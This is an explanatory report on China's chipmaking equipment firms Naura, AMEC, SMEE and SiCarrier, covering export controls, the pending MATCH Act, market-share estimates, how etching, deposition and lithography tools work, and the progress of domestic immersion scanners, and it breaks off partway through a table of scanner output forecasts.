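# China's chip equipment makers: Naura, AMEC, SMEE and SiCarrier

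## Chipmaking machines, the export controls and China's plan to replace imports

Naura, AMEC, SMEE and SiCarrier are Chinese companies that build wafer fabrication equipment, the machines that make circuits on a silicon wafer. Naura, in Beijing, and AMEC, in Shanghai, mainly sell machines for etching (removing material in a chosen pattern) and deposition (laying down thin films). SMEE, also in Shanghai, works on lithography, the step that prints the pattern. SiCarrier is a younger firm in Shenzhen with reported ties to Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company. All four have state funding and want to replace the machines that Chinese chip factories (fabs) have mostly bought abroad.

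Few foreign companies supply chipmaking machines. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the six largest by revenue: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest of Japan. Advantest mostly makes machines that test chips, so the other five are the main foreign suppliers of machines used in building circuits on the wafer.

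### One layer of a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab builds each layer with roughly the same steps. First, a deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the leading makers of deposition machines. Next, a machine called a track spins a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, over the film and bakes it. Tokyo Electron has most of the market for tracks.

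The lithography scanner then shines light through a mask to project the circuit pattern onto the resist, one small field of the wafer at a time. ASML dominates this step, with Nikon and Canon of Japan far behind. The wafer then returns to the track, where a developer washes away the resist that the light has changed (in the most common type of resist), leaving a stencil. In the etcher, a plasma eats into the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials also lead in etching. Other machines strip off the leftover resist and clean the wafer, and the Japanese firm Screen is strong in this business.

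Between these steps, KLA's machines check the wafer for defects and measure the width of the lines and the overlay, which is how accurately the new layer is aligned with the one below. If the fab catches a bad print before etching, it can wash off the resist and try again, but after etching the mistake is permanent. The cycle repeats dozens of times for an advanced chip.

AI chips need logic circuits of about the 7nm generation or newer ("7nm" is a trade name and no longer a measured length). China's output of AI chips therefore depends on how many wafers its fabs can process on machines precise enough to make such circuits, and on how many chips per wafer work. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, a fab has to make its densest layers with several exposures or with extra deposition and etching steps. Each added step takes machine time and increases the risk of ruining the chip.

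Newcomers find this business very hard to enter. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found serious weaknesses among Chinese firms in almost every type of equipment, and singled out lithography, measurement and inspection. It described a lack of willing customers as a bigger obstacle than money, since it judged that the subsidies on offer probably exceeded what the young industry could absorb. A machine reaches the speed and reliability a fab demands only after years of testing inside fabs, and Chinese toolmakers struggled to find customers willing to do this testing. Fabs had little reason to risk their wafers on an unproven etcher when they could buy a proven one from Lam. The export controls have since given them more reason to try Chinese machines.

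### The controls from 2019 to 2024

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China long before the current dispute. CSIS cites a 2002 government review that described the policy as selling older equipment to China and reserving advanced equipment for allies. Over time, the US allowed China to buy more advanced equipment, on what officials called a "sliding scale".

The newer, tighter policy began with an EUV scanner that ASML was due to ship to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. In July 2019, American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to ship it, according to Reuters reporting that CSIS relies on. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

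In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which bars organisations from receiving controlled American goods without a licence. The strictest terms covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below. This left a large gap, because most etching and deposition machines work across several generations of chips, and a supplier could often argue that a tool was not unique to the advanced ones.

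The October 2022 rules closed much of the gap by basing controls on what a fab makes. American suppliers now needed a licence to equip any Chinese fab producing logic chips at 16/14nm or below, or memory chips past set thresholds. The rules also barred American citizens and residents from supporting such fabs. They cut off much of the foreign help available to Chinese toolmakers too, which mattered at least as much to the four firms. Until then, CSIS notes, foreign companies could generally sell these toolmakers critical subcomponents and expert advice legally.

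Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July. From September, the Dutch government required export licences for ASML's more capable immersion scanners, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. ASML could still sell older immersion models.

The Commerce Department issued its last big package of export controls in December 2024. It restricted two dozen more types of equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and added 140 names to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also claimed authority over certain foreign-made machines containing American technology, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

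The Commerce Department added SMEE to the Entity List in December 2022, and Naura and SiCarrier in the December 2024 package, but left AMEC out both times. The Pentagon put AMEC on a separate list of companies it considers tied to the Chinese military. That list does not by itself block exports, but it can drive away investors and bars companies from Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon named AMEC in January 2021, removed it that June, named it again in January 2024 and removed it in December 2024, after AMEC had sued.

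The export controls both help and hurt Chinese toolmakers. Naura or AMEC gains a customer when the rules stop SMIC from buying an American etcher, but Naura's own etchers are harder to build when it can't buy American parts. Analysts disagree about whether the controls have, on balance, sped up or slowed down the replacement of foreign machines.

Foreign firms kept selling chipmaking machines to China. CSIS found that the three big American suppliers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. It thinks Chinese fabs most likely bought early because they expected tighter rules. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still putting their earlier purchases to use. Many foreign machines were probably still waiting to be installed then, and this stock softens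 the effect of any ban on new sales.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

A ban on servicing would affect scanners already in use, because they need parts and skilled maintenance for as long as they run. That is one reason the debate in Washington now centres on the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), introduced in April 2026 as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. The bill's Senate leads are the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it.

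The House sponsor's summary, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, describes two main prohibitions. The first would ban sales of the hardest-to-replace equipment to anyone in China, even fabs making older chips. This equipment would include at least immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers, which etch at very low temperatures. The second would apply restrictions like those of the Entity List to exports, servicing and technical support for every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

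Most of this equipment is not American, so the bill depends on allies. A March draft of the House text, the *MATCH Act* (2026), gives American agencies 150 days from enactment to publish the new controls and allies the same 150 days to adopt matching rules. If allies do not, Washington would apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Under that rule, Washington claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that rely on American technology, as ASML's scanners and Tokyo Electron's etchers all do to some degree. A company that kept servicing its machines in China could then face fines or lose its access to American technology. This would in effect end the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands had in 2024.

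Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has argued that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That is not literally true, since Chinese fabs already own many foreign machines and the four firms sell some of the others they need. The bill's servicing ban supports his argument better, because it would affect every advanced or nearly advanced fab in China, as The Next Web reported when the committee approved the bill.

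The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Its foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Money is also at stake, since China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues instead that a ban would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, though it may still be right. Beijing has threatened countermeasures. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), in the state-run People's Daily Online, cites April 2026 regulations that let China retaliate against foreign laws it regards as unlawfully extraterritorial.

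The bill's supporters have sought to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item carried by Sen. Banks's office, reported that the Senate version would include it. By late August it had been included, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep it in, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). It was still not law on 7 December, when *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported that Congress was due to vote later that month. By then, JP Morgan had cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese demand to dry up if the restrictions took effect.

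A second measure, now on hold, would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It would stop unlisted subsidiaries from buying what their parents cannot. The Commerce Department issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November, during a trade truce with China. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then the ownership test does not apply to the subsidiaries of Naura, SMEE or SiCarrier.

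### China's plan to replace imports

China wanted to make its own chipmaking machines well before other countries tried to stop it from buying theirs. The government's 2006 long-range science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and launched state "mega projects" to pursue it. In September 2015, a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the country's industrial strategy, set targets for equipment, which CSIS translates as follows:

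| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 50 percent Chinese-made equipment for 90–32nm processes | before 2020 |
| 50 percent Chinese-made lithography machines at 90nm | before 2020 |
| 30 percent Chinese-made equipment for 20–14nm processes | before 2025 |
| Immersion DUV scanners produced in China | before 2025 |
| EUV scanners produced in China | before 2030 |

CSIS calls the percentages "localization rates" but does not specify whether they measure yearly purchases or installed tools. Fabs keep their machines for many years, so the installed share trails far behind the share of new orders. In September 2024, the research firm Bernstein expected China to beat the roadmap's targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment.

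Much of the money comes through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It works more like a state-owned investor than a grant programme, taking stakes in chip companies that it can later sell. The first phase, in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan and went mostly into fabs. The second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan and gave more weight to equipment and materials. The third, set up in May 2024, is the largest, at 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Its shareholders include the big state banks, and chipmaking equipment is one of its priorities. The fund took a stake in AMEC as early as 2015. According to CSIS, Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the October 2022 rules.

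CSET had noticed that China's chip equipment makers lacked willing customers. Money could not solve that problem, but fear of the export controls began to. CSIS, citing Nikkei Asia, writes that in 2019 the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its production, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant American export control applied to YMTC at the time.

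In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese authorities were now requiring at least half the equipment for any new chipmaking capacity to be Chinese-made. The government had published no such rule. According to Reuters, officials applied it when companies sought approval to build or expand a fab. They usually rejected plans that fell short, but relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines where Chinese tools did not yet exist.

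Such a rule would count purchases for new lines but not affect the foreign machines in existing fabs. Lithography accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of a fab's equipment spending. If officials count by value, a chipmaker could buy every scanner from ASML and every inspection tool from KLA, and still reach one half by ordering its etching, deposition and cleaning machines at home. The rule would therefore help Naura and AMEC much more than SMEE, because chipmakers would have little reason to risk buying an SMEE scanner.

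## Naura and AMEC: etching and deposition tools and the market they have won

Chinese firms already sell etching and deposition machines in large numbers, and fabs without EUV scanners rely on them more than other fabs do.

### How the machines work

An etcher turns a gas into a plasma inside a vacuum chamber. The plasma contains radicals, electrically neutral fragments that drift in all directions and react readily with the wafer. It also contains ions, which carry a charge, so a voltage can drive them straight down. Radicals alone would etch sideways under the stencil as well as downwards, but ions make it possible to cut vertical walls.

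The two main kinds of etcher make the plasma differently. A capacitively coupled etcher (CCP) holds the wafer between two metal plates and applies a radio-frequency voltage across them. The ions hit the wafer with high energy, which suits insulators such as silicon oxide. An inductively coupled etcher (ICP) makes the plasma with a coil, and a separate power supply under the wafer sets the energy of the ions. Engineers can therefore combine a dense plasma with low-energy ions, which suits silicon and the fine details of logic chips. *Inductively Coupled Plasma etching of amorphous silicon nanostructures over nanotopography* (2013) reports that changing the power that accelerates the ions barely affected the etch rate of silicon, because radicals did most of the etching, but strongly affected the etch rate of silicon oxide.

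The hardest etching job is in 3D NAND, the type of flash memory that YMTC makes. Manufacturers stack hundreds of alternating layers of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, then etch narrow holes through the whole stack. *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026) puts the aspect ratio of these holes, their depth divided by their width, at 100 or more. At a ratio of 100, a hole 100 nanometres wide is 10 micrometres deep. Only about 1 percent of the radicals reach the bottom, so ions have to do most of the etching there. *From Basics to Frontiers* (2023), a review of plasma work on polymers, explains that etching also slows as a hole deepens, because fewer ions get in and waste products escape slowly. The walls can also bow, making the hole wider in some places than in others.

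Deposition machines lay films in three main ways. In physical vapour deposition (PVD), ions knock atoms off a solid block, usually metal, and the atoms settle on the wafer. Because the atoms travel in nearly straight lines, they coat the walls of deep holes poorly. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits that reaction in two. The first gas sticks to the surface until it fills every free site, the machine pumps out the rest, and a second gas reacts with what has stuck. Each cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms, so the process is slow, but the film is equally thick at the top and bottom of a hole.

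### Naura

Naura was founded in 2001, and the Beijing city government controls it through a state holding company. In October 2026, Naura said it would change auditors because the old firm was not on the approved list of Naura's parent organisation, according to Phoenix's *北方华创涨停* (2026), a Chinese news report on Naura's accounts.

CSIS records $1.3 billion in state support for Naura in 2021, a large sum for a company whose net profit the following year was 2.35 billion yuan (about $350 million), according to Phoenix's *北方华创2026年Q3净利润达53.92亿元，接近去年全年水平* (2026). CSIS likens the support to the Big Fund's equity investment in AMEC, so most of it was probably new capital rather than grants.

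Naura makes a very wide range of chip tools. The Securities Times's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026) lists machines for etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning and bonding, as well as tracks and ion implanters, which shoot atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. Naura also makes equipment for solar cells and batteries. CSIS's industry sources put those businesses at about 18 percent of revenue in 2024, so Naura's total sales overstate the size of its chip business.

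Naura has widened its range further by buying other firms. It took control of Kingsemi, which makes tracks, and in October began buying all of Beijing Nuohe Jianwei, according to Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). The second purchase looks like a bet on future technology. Nuohe Jianwei makes hybrid bonding machines, which join chips in advanced packaging. Naura agreed to pay 405 million yuan for the company, although it lost about 30 million yuan in 2025 and had no revenue in the first half of 2026. Phoenix reports that the seller is an investment fund in which Naura holds 16 percent through a subsidiary.

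Naura's net profit rose to 5.62 billion yuan in 2024 and fell to 5.52 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue rose 15 percent to 31.5 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) and net profit rose 5 percent to 5.4 billion. Third-quarter revenue was only 1.3 percent higher than a year earlier. Naura said tight supplies of some materials had put pressure on deliveries. Weak demand is a less likely explanation, since customers' prepayments had grown 23.5 percent since the start of the year. Naura's inventory had reached 33.9 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the whole nine months. Toolmakers always carry large inventories, but a shortage of a few parts can add to them by leaving many machines unfinished.

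### AMEC

AMEC started in Shanghai in 2004. Its founders had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials, which are now its competitors, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015.

AMEC has a narrower product range than Naura and depends more on etching. It has developed 54 types of machine, 26 of them etchers, and by the end of June 2026 more than 8,800 of its chambers were running on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A chamber is the part of a machine where the processing happens, and one machine can have several. The total passed 9,300 by the end of September, according to Yang's *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (2026). These are AMEC's own cumulative figures, and they don't separate older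 generations of chips from newer ones.

The evidence on AMEC's most advanced work is weaker. China Daily writes that 5nm production lines reportedly use its etchers, but names neither the fab nor the steps. A 5nm chip needs many etching steps, some much easier than others, so AMEC could supply such a line without being Lam's equal. In its October results, AMEC said its machines were performing several key etching steps for advanced logic and memory in large-scale production, according to Yicai's *中微公司：前三季度净利润41.34亿元，同比增长241.31%* (2026). This claim is stronger, but it comes from the company and does not specify a node.

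AMEC also says that its etchers cover more than 95 percent of applications. This figure counts the jobs its machines can do, and its share of sales is far smaller. Yang reports that, for etching the very deep holes in memory chips, AMEC says only that its machines' performance in production is steadily improving.

AMEC's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 28 percent to 10.3 billion yuan, and its net profit more than tripled to 4.13 billion, but much of that profit came from investments rather than selling machines. National Business Daily's *中微公司：第三季度净利润同比增长159%* (2026) reports gains on share investments of about 1.94 billion yuan, and also a 953 million yuan gain from selling part of AMEC's stake in Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition machines. Without one-off items, profit was 1.62 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *中微公司：2026年第三季度净利润13.09亿元，同比增长159.02%*. That was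 83 percent more than a year earlier, even though AMEC spent 31 percent of its revenue on research and development, compared with about 17 percent at Naura.

### Their share of the world market

The best public figures on market share come from CSET, which analyses sales data that toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights. In its July 2025 study, CSET found that Chinese firms had grown from under 3 percent of the world market for etching and cleaning machines in 2019 to almost 9 percent in 2024. In deposition they went from 2 to 7 percent. The progress was uneven across types of machine:

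| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Change since 2019 | Main Chinese sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma (dry) etching | 11% | +9 points | Naura and AMEC, about 5% each |
| Physical vapour deposition | 10% | +9 points | Naura |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 7% | +6 points | Piotech, Naura |
| Atomic layer deposition | under 1% | no gain | none of note |

American firms still had 59 percent of the plasma etching market and 86 percent of physical vapour deposition. Atomic layer deposition matters most for AI chips, because the most advanced processes depend on it.

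*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an update with 2025 data, puts Chinese firms' market share at 10.2 percent in etching and cleaning and 9.8 percent in deposition. Their share was highest in machines that polish the wafer flat between layers, at 12.6 percent. In lithography it was 0.2 percent. The largest gains over 2024 were 2.8 percentage points in ion implanters and 2.4 in deposition. Their share of etching and cleaning rose by more than one point.

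The CSET figures leave out machines that a company builds only for its own use, which could matter for Huawei. They also don't record where each machine went. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly to Chinese fabs, so their share of the Chinese market is much higher than their share of the world market.

A ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net is more flattering. It placed Naura fifth in the world by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, with AMEC thirteenth and SMEE twentieth, according to China Daily. The four companies above Naura are ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. KLA is not among them, although its revenue of about $12 billion a year is well above even the highest forecast for Naura that China Daily cites, roughly $7.5 billion. The ranking probably excludes inspection machines, which KLA makes. Brokers' forecasts of 47 to 52 billion yuan for Naura's 2025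 revenue look too high, since its latest accounts imply about 27 billion for the first nine months.

### Why the domestic share is both 35 and 23 percent

Chinese machines accounted for about 23 percent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025. They made up 35 percent of the machines installed in Chinese fabs, up from 25 percent in 2024. Both 2025 figures come from the Chinese research firm JW Insights and are reported by Lee (2026) in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, published in South Korea's Electronic Times. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives the same figures for installed machines.

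The installed share is higher than the other figure, when it would normally be lower, because it is measured in machines rather than money. A fab can buy several Chinese cleaning machines for the price of one ASML scanner.

The jump from 25 to 35 percent is still hard to believe as a measure of every machine in use. If fabs scrapped nothing in 2025, the total number of machines would have had to grow by 15 percent to move the share that far, even if every new machine were Chinese. If 60 percent of the new machines were Chinese, the total would have had to grow by 40 percent. More likely, the figure counts machines that fabs installed during the year, or the method changed. If both figures describe the same year's new machines, the average foreign machine cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one, which is plausible.

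### Thin margins and too many rivals

Naura's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, fell from 41.4 to 39.4 percent over the first nine months of 2026. Applied Materials (2026) reports a gross margin of 50.3 percent for its quarter to July, when its revenue was about twice Naura's over those nine months. The Securities Times reports that Naura attributed the fall to the cost of upgrading parts in new machines that customers were still testing, and to discounts for some bulk buyers.

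The first reason is fairly encouraging because it means fabs are now testing Chinese machines, and the cost should fall once a machine passes. Piotech's gross margin rose by more than 8 points over the same period, which it credited to larger volumes and to new machines reaching mass production. But Piotech was unusual. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by between 14 and 49 percent in the first half of 2026, but most of them did not raise their margins.

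Discounts may be harder to avoid, because the export controls opened the market to every Chinese toolmaker at once, including newer rivals to Naura and AMEC such as SiCarrier. Wang Zhiyue, who heads the secretariat of a Chinese equipment industry association, told Yicai Global that many types of machine have more than 10 or even 20 domestic developers with similar products, and that price wars are common. Wang thinks the overlap is worst in packaging and testing equipment, since machines for building circuits take more money and time to develop. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, calls consolidation inevitable, though AMEC has an interest in saying so because it is a likely buyer. It has already bought control of Hangzhou Sizone, which makes polishing machines.

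Most of the sales also appear to be for older generations of chips. In 2024, Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that the equipment Chinese firms sold was almost exclusively for such chips. A later CSIS paper by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, estimates that Chinese firms supply 40 percent of the domestic market in etching and thin-film deposition, but says the gains probably come from mature nodes. It gives the example of Naura, which reportedly makes 60 percent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28nm lines. AMEC is an important exception if its claims about advanced logic and memory are correct.

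### Did the export controls cause the growth?

Allen's 2024 paper argues against the common view that export controls created China's toolmaking industry. The 2015 targets and much of the state money came before the October 2022 rules. Research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. AMEC says its sales have grown by more than 35 percent a year on average since 2012, which fits this pattern. Allen also points to solar cells. China came to dominate that industry even though the United States never restricted the machines that make the cells, a type of equipment Naura sells. In Allen's view, the difficulty of the technology predicts Chinese progress better than the controls do.

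Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials keener to replace foreign machines, but argues that motivation alone was not enough. In his account, the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese buyers while toolmakers could still get American parts and advice. The rules of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help when enthusiasm was already close to its peak, so growth slowed. Another possible explanation, he says, is that fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones. He says the data cannot settle the matter.

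Chinese toolmakers were still small in 2023. By Allen's figures, they had 3.2 percent of world equipment sales by value and 9.6 percent of purchases in China, though the research firm Bernstein put their share in China at 15 percent.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put much more weight on demand. They argue that state support from 2014 achieved little through 2021 because Chinese fabs did not want Chinese machines, and that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. This fits CSET's older finding that a lack of willing customers held toolmakers back more than a lack of money. If demand was the main obstacle, then wanting to replace imports was a large part of succeeding at it, and Allen's distinction is somewhat weaker.

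Some of the timing supports them. CSET found that Chinese companies' share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, right after the October 2022 rules. Piotech won nearly all of its share of the chemical vapour deposition market in 2023 and 2024. But polishing machines are simpler than etchers, and one company, Hwatsing, accounts for almost all of the rise in polishing.

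The domestic-share figures are weaker evidence than Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell suggest. The three writers describe a rise from 10–15 percent of the market before the controls to 35 percent in 2025, but the 35 percent is a share of installed machines. The comparable figure for purchases is 23 percent. They also say that 35 percent exceeds the Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent, but that target was for equipment at 20–14nm, while the 35 percent covers equipment for every kind of chip.

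Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases still rose substantially, from between 9.6 and 15 percent in 2023 to about 23 percent in 2025, if the research firms' estimates are comparable. The toolmakers have clearly achieved some of their aims, and faster than Allen's paper suggested they would. It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused, because officials were also pressing fabs to buy Chinese tools, state funding continued, and Chinese chipmakers were adding capacity for older chips, where domestic machines are strongest. According to Lee, a worldwide equipment shortage has since given buyers another reason to order from domestic suppliers.

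A share of total purchases also can't show whether Chinese machines are replacing foreign ones in the hardest steps. CSET's figures by type of machine are more useful for that, and in 2024 they showed almost no sales of Chinese machines for atomic layer deposition.

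## SMEE and the first Chinese immersion scanners

Chinese fabs still print nearly all their fine patterns on foreign scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the Chinese-made share of lithography purchases within China in 2025 at 18 percent, which is hard to reconcile with CSET's figure of 0.2 percent of world sales. ASML's revenue suggests that China makes up about a third of the world market, so 18 percent of Chinese spending would be about 6 percent of world sales. The 18 percent is therefore probably a share of machines bought, not money spent, and most of those machines are for packaging or older chips.

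### How finely a scanner can print

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a dense, regular pattern, and the half-pitch is roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist and the way light falls on the mask. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and printing gets harder as it approaches that limit.

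Immersion scanners use 193nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. In air it can't exceed 1, and the best dry scanners reach about 0.93. With k1 at 0.27, an immersion scanner's half-pitch is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 39nm. With the same k1, it would be about 56nm for a dry scanner and about 11nm for an EUV scanner with 13.5nm light and an aperture of 0.33. The label "28nm" means that a scanner can print the layers of a 28nm-generation chip without splitting them into several exposures, not that it prints lines 28nm apart.

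Chipmakers get denser patterns from the same scanner through multiple patterning. The simplest way is to print and etch every second line, then print and etch the others in the gaps. Two 77nm-pitch patterns combine into one with a pitch of about 39nm and a half-pitch of 19nm. The overlay has to be very good, because a 5nm error between the two exposures narrows one gap by about a quarter and widens the next by the same amount.

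Another method relies less on overlay. The fab prints temporary lines 77nm apart, coats them with an even film and etches straight down, so that the film remains only on the side walls. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two walls in place of each. Repeating the process doubles the number of lines again, leaving them about 19nm apart. The fab still needs extra masks to cut these long lines into useful shapes. It also needs very even films, usually made by atomic layer deposition, an area where Chinese toolmakers are weak.

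Multiple patterning is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7nm process without EUV needs about 19 masks for multiple patterning, up to the second layer of wiring, compared with about 10 with EUV. Because each wafer needs nearly twice as many exposures, a scanner of a given speed finishes about half as many wafers.

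Yield falls too. The same article cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC's 7nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, roughly double that of TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes. If that means defects per square centimetre, and they fall at random, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−density × area). That would be 87 percent for SMIC and 93 percent for TSMC on a phone chip of one square centimetre, but 33 percent and 57 percent on an AI chip of eight square centimetres. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) similarly concludes that SMIC's newer N+3 process, which makes phone chips without EUV, would probably have low yields on large AI chips.

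CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China's 7nm chips came from ASML machines bought before the restrictions, so SMIC did not need a Chinese scanner to make them.

### SMEE's record

SMEE began in 2002 as the lead contractor in a state project to build a dry scanner with 193nm light. The project fell well short and the state tried again in 2008, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasting AI. In 2011 SMEE had a prototype, the SSA600, meant for 90nm chips. Around the same time it sold a simpler scanner that used 248nm light from a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser and brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest.

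The SSA600 never sold steadily, although SMEE said in May 2025 that the scanner was in mass production, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an equipment executive described seeing a chipmaker's SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year. This is one anecdote from an unnamed person at another toolmaker, but it fits the sales record.

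SMEE did much better with packaging, where patterns are far coarser. In 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES, and kept the harder work on scanners for wafers.

The promised 28nm immersion machine is the SSA800. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that SMEE had succeeded in building it, then quickly deleted the post. Rumours started again two years later, when China's science ministry awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for the SSC800/10. But that model is a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110nm and an overlay of 15nm, which is too coarse for the double patterning described above, where the gaps are only about 19nm wide.

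At the SEMICON China trade show in March 2026, SMEE's display presented its lithography as entirely developed in-house, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026). SMEE reportedly also said there that a customer was in the last stage of validating the 28nm immersion machine, but TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) takes this from a post on East Money, a Chinese investors' website. Kuai Keji's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a Chinese tech news item, claims that the machine passed acceptance in 2025 and entered volume production in 2026. It gives no source, so this is best treated as a rumour.

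SMEE's statement at an import fair in Shanghai in November 2026 is better evidence and more modest. The Shanghai Securities News reported that SMEE had two new dry scanners on sale, the SSC800, which uses KrF light, and the SSB800, which uses the longer i-line wavelength of 365nm. SMEE said that more than 90 percent of their key parts were Chinese, and that its machines had processed over 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers and were available for work more than 92 percent of the time. It claimed to match foreign rivals in image quality but said it was still catching up in overlay and throughput. It did not list an immersion scanner, possibly because its immersion engineers now work for another company.

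### Yuliangsheng, Aishengna and the machines in testing

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with SiCarrier. The machine was for 28nm chips, but SMIC was using it with multiple patterning to make 7nm-class ones. According to TrendForce, the newspaper's sources thought 5nm was possible in theory, but at a much lower yield. SMIC did not expect to use the scanner in production before 2027. The Financial Times compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, a machine from about 2008.

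On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners. A day later, Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, which relied on one unnamed person. That person said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

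Company records support part of this account. Aishengna has the same address as Yuliangsheng, and one of its two state-owned shareholders is Shanghai Electric, which also has ties to SMEE. Aishengna has no website, though it was set up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The records do not show that it makes scanners, and none of the companies answered Reuters' questions.

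Reports differ on how many machines to expect. The Information put the number at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in September that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of 2026. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027.

| Report | Chinese immersion scanners | Compared with ASML |
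|---|---|---|
| The Information | about 5 in 2026 | 4% of shipments |
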